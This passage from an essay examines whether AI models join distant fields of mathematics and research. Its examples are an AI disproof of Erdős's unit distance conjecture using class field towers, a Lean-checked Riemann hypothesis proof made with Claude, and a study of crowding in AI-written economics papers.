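The distance has to fit inside the grid, so the number of points must be at least roughly the squared distance. Each new row of the table doubles the number of neighbours but requires a grid many times larger, and this factor increases from row to row because the primes get larger. The number of unit distances therefore grows as n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n increases.

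Erdős conjectured that it shrinks to zero for every arrangement of points. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved the best upper bound, a constant times n^(4/3), in 1984, so the conjecture could still have been wrong.

### Number fields of growing degree

OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with the integers of larger number fields. A number field is the set of rational numbers enlarged by the roots of a polynomial, and its degree measures the size of the enlargement. The field that contains the Gaussian integers has degree 2. The model used fields of degree 2f, for larger and larger f, in which a single ordinary prime can split into f pairs of factors. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f products, so the number of choices for the same prime grows exponentially with the degree.

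Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which explains that the larger fields create two problems. The first is that unique factorisation can fail, so a product of factors may not correspond to an actual number in the field. The products fall into h classes, where h is the class number, so at least one class contains at least 1/h of them. Comparing the products in that class gives actual numbers of length exactly 1. The second problem is that the field's integers may be more thinly spread, which mathematicians measure by the discriminant.

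Both quantities stay manageable if the discriminant grows no faster than a fixed number raised to the power of the degree. Golod and Shafarevich had already shown how to construct infinite sequences of such fields, called class field towers. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to make chosen primes split at every stage.

The integers of each field form a grid in 2f dimensions. Taking the part of the grid inside a bounded region and projecting it onto a plane gives the final arrangement. Leaving aside a factor of 2, it has at most A^f points and at least B^f unit distances, where A and B stay the same as f grows. If B is larger than A, the number of unit distances is at least

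n^(log B / log A)

and this exponent is greater than 1 however large f becomes. For instance, if A were 100 and B were 110, the exponent would be about 1.02. The conjecture is therefore false, because for infinitely many n there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed positive number.

OpenAI's proof did not give a value for δ, and the short version by Alon and colleagues gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), one of the nine, sharpened every step in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem* and reached 0.014. With this value, each doubling of the number of points raises the guaranteed number of unit distances per point by about 1 percent, whereas in Erdős's grid the percentage gain shrinks toward zero.

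### From geometry to number theory

The proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built a system around it to search through proof strategies. The model produced the mathematics in a single attempt, and people then improved the presentation with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

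The problem is about points and distances, so a strictly confined model should have kept to geometry and combinatorics. In the chain of thought quoted by Alon and colleagues, the model wrote that the best arrangements can always consist of algebraic numbers, though perhaps of enormous degree. It then considered whether the degree was "a source of possible counterexamples" and wrote that number fields "deserve a closer look".

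According to Shankar, another of the nine, the model went quickly through a vast range of ideas from many parts of mathematics before reaching that idea, and most of its effort went into looking for a counterexample. Once it had the crucial idea, it worked out the proof methodically.

A search like this could succeed even if the model strongly tended to stay in one domain. If only one in a thousand of its ideas about a geometry problem involved number fields, its first answer would almost never use them. But if the ideas were independent, a chain of thought with a thousand of them would include number fields about 63 percent of the time. The model would still have to recognise the idea as promising, which is easier in mathematics than in most subjects because a few calculations can show whether an approach works. Domain inference would then delay the model in reaching the right field but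 not prevent it from getting there. Writing out intermediate results would also let the model use what it found in one field when working in another, as in the two-hop tests.

OpenAI also published a chart showing how its models' success rate on this problem varied with the computing time allowed per answer. A success rate can't show whether early ideas stay within one domain, though, because a short attempt may fail for lack of time to finish a long proof. It would be more informative to run the model many times and record, in order, the field each idea came from. The published chain of thought can't provide this record because it is an abridged version of one successful run.

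### Why people had missed it

Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, lists four conditions that a person would have had to meet to find the construction, and the model met all of them. The person would have had to spend a lot of time on the conjecture, try seriously to disprove it, believe that it was worth extending Erdős's grid to other number fields, and know enough class field theory to see that suitable fields exist.

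Only the last two conditions involve another field. The second condition may have been just as hard to meet, since Erdős always maintained that the conjecture was true and most experts agreed. Gowers, who had thought about the problem a little, says it never occurred to him to look for a counterexample. A model that imitated a typical writer on this problem would have tried to prove the conjecture, so the model's preference for counterexamples fits poorly with the simplest version of the simulator view. Post-training may be responsible, since it rewards a model for solving problems rather than for sharing experts' beliefs about them.

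Mathematicians also had a technical reason to give up early. The obvious way to extend Erdős's grid is to choose one larger number field and take more and more of its integers. Sawin explains that this gives the same bound as the original grid whichever field one chooses, so nothing in the result suggests trying a sequence of fields. Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample using a sequence of fields whose degree stayed bounded, and made no progress. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found the idea daunting because so many changing quantities are hard to track and the effort often fails. He suggests that AI systems may have the advantage of being able to persist longer with such work.

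Gowers offers a way to measure how hard such a proof is to find. Suppose an expert could reconstruct it from hints that take k bits to write down. An expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities, so the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to reconstruct the proof from the right hints. Ten bits of hints would mean about a thousand attempts, and 40 bits about a trillion.

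For the unit distance problem, the first hint is to look for a counterexample. This takes only one bit, but Gowers counts it as worth more because it goes against what most experts believed. The next hint is to generalise the known construction, and another, which Sawin suggested, is to let the degree of the fields increase while keeping the primes small. Gowers thinks the whole series is fairly short. Guth and Katz's solution to a related problem of Erdős's used several surprising ideas, and he suspects an expert would have needed a much longer series of hints to find it.

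On this account, the model did well because it has an encyclopaedic knowledge of mathematics and because little is lost when it tries things that will probably fail. Gowers expected AI to move beyond proofs with short hints, and predicted that it would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had seemed.

### How far apart were the fields?

The unit distance problem was already connected to number theory, since Erdős's construction relies on sums of two squares. Mathematicians had also applied class field towers to related problems. Alon and colleagues mention that Lenstra used them to construct codes, and that Litsyn and Tsfasman used them to pack spheres in many dimensions. The step that produces numbers of length 1 resembles an argument that Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used for a different purpose. The new part was applying fields of growing degree to this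 problem.

The training data therefore probably included papers that used similar number theory to construct grids with useful geometric properties. If so, the disproof was a new instance of a kind of combination already in the training data. Small models handled new sums of waves much better after training on one kind of sum, and the same could apply here. The disproof provides less evidence about pairs of fields that are rarely combined, such as contract law and number theory.

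Wood believes the mathematicians who wrote the companion paper, or others with similar expertise, could have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together a month earlier to look for one, but nobody had a reason to. Litt, another author, suggests that some well-known problems stay open because solving them takes ideas from an area that most people working on them don't know. If human authors keep to their own fields, a model that imitates them faithfully should too. But the model has learned from authors in both fields, so it doesn't need to bring anyone together.

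### Later proofs

In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of further results. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, independently checked the proof and confirmed it.

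This proof draws on many areas, most of them within number theory. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that it uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), one part bounds sums over primes using Galois representations and theta lifts, which convert functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. A second part uses mathematical analysis to turn that bound into a statement about the zeros of the zeta function, which are the subject of the hypothesis.

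In his own statement, Alpöge describes a more specific connection. Stepanov had proved an analogous hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His proof relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude came to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, and Claude suggested that the chain have √X links for a sum over the primes up to X.

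The Riemann proof is weaker evidence than the unit distance proof that a model draws on other domains unprompted, because Alpöge had already set the direction. He had combined two different ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them, and Claude then went far beyond what he had done. The work took months of expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

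In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tony Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, tried to measure how many fields a proof joins. He used a program to sort highly cited mathematics papers into 35 fields and assign the steps of five Lean proofs to those fields. Two of the proofs were found with AI, and three, including Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, were found by people. The Riemann proof covered the most fields, 12, and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, 29 percent. The measurement is rough because the program assigned each step to a field based on the names of the step's file and of the results in that file.

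A proof's first version may also use more fields than it needs. In October, OpenAI released a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, which settled another old question about primes. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians soon posted simpler versions, often with the help of AI. The undergraduate Kevin Barreto had been trying to use more elementary methods, and his version is three pages long. The Riemann proof may get shorter in the same way. Until people understand it better, they can't tell which of its connections between fields are essential.

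In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede's main complaint is that a proof must give people insight and the AI proofs do not. This is a serious objection to treating such proofs as the goal of mathematics. It has less force against the claim that a model combined several areas correctly, because a computer can confirm that each result in a Lean proof follows from the ones it uses.

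### Successes and failures

One correct proof is enough to show that language models can join distant fields, however many attempts failed. The unit distance proof therefore refutes Wyeth's claim as a statement about what models can do, although the claim may have been accurate when he made it. The synthesis claim is harder to refute because it is about how well models do across fields, and a list of successes can't show how often models fail.

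Successes can look impressive even when they are rare. If a model could solve only 2 percent of problems that need two distant fields, it would still have an 87 percent chance of solving at least one in a list of 100. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that Bloom's website lists about 1,000 of Erdős's problems, of which about 380 had solutions by September 2025. People, AI, or both together solved around 50 more in early 2026, and several of the solutions were no harder than a challenging homework exercise. Wood points out that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong.

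Selection is less of a concern for the Riemann hypothesis than for earlier results, where one could suspect that AI had solved famous problems that happened to suit it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who notes that people had named the hypothesis in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. But we can't estimate a success rate from a single problem, even one chosen in advance.

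To measure whether confinement to one field limits a model, researchers could take open problems that have since been solved, sort them by whether the known solution stays within one field, and give them to a model whose training data ended before the solutions appeared. They would need to match the two groups for difficulty, perhaps by using Gowers's hints. If confinement does limit the model, it should need more attempts when the solution comes from another field, and a hint that names the field should help more than an equally short hint about something else.

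Synthesis is also easier to use in mathematics, because people can discard wrong answers. A model that joins two fields badly 99 times and well once is valuable if a computer can pick out the good attempt. The widow's lawyer has no such check, so if a model produces a hundred theories linking the drug to the hospital's duty of care, someone who understands both subjects has to read them, and a wrong theory may look as convincing as a right one.

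### Research on unfamiliar topics

Economics is closer to the lawyer's situation, because no program can certify that a paper is right. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026), a working paper from the Geneva Graduate Institute, examines whether AI agents write better economics papers on widely studied topics. The papers come from a University of Zurich project in which agents find public data, analyse it and write a complete study. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, then compares the papers in pairs, and the results give each one an Elo score, as in chess.

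Zampa measured how crowded a paper's topic was by comparing its abstract with about 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000. A paper had a high crowding score if the 100 most similar abstracts were very close to its own in meaning. The main analysis covered 928 papers by AI and 41 by people, and adjusted for how many matches each paper was in and how many were against AI papers.

Among the AI papers, each standard deviation of crowdedness went with a rise of 45 Elo points (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 83). The effect is modest, since by the usual Elo formula a 45-point lead means winning about 56 percent of matches. Among the human papers, the rise was 11 points (−34 to 56). The human papers scored much higher on average, at 1743 points against 1263.

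The judge may have preferred familiar topics. Zampa argues that such a judge would also have favoured human papers on crowded topics, but 41 papers are too few to rule out this explanation. On the Elo scale, the difference between the AI and human effects was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though it was clearer on a second, more cautious measure of performance. The human papers also came from leading journals, whose authors and referees may have made sure that papers on unusual topics were good.

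If the effect is real, it suggests that agents depend on having many similar papers to learn from. This may have nothing to do with combining fields, because a topic can be rare without involving a second field. The measure also includes only economics abstracts, so a paper that applied well-known methods from epidemiology to unemployment might look isolated even though the agent had learned from a vast literature on both. Comparing such papers with ones on obscure topics within economics would show whether agents have trouble combining fields or just have trouble when there is little to imitate.
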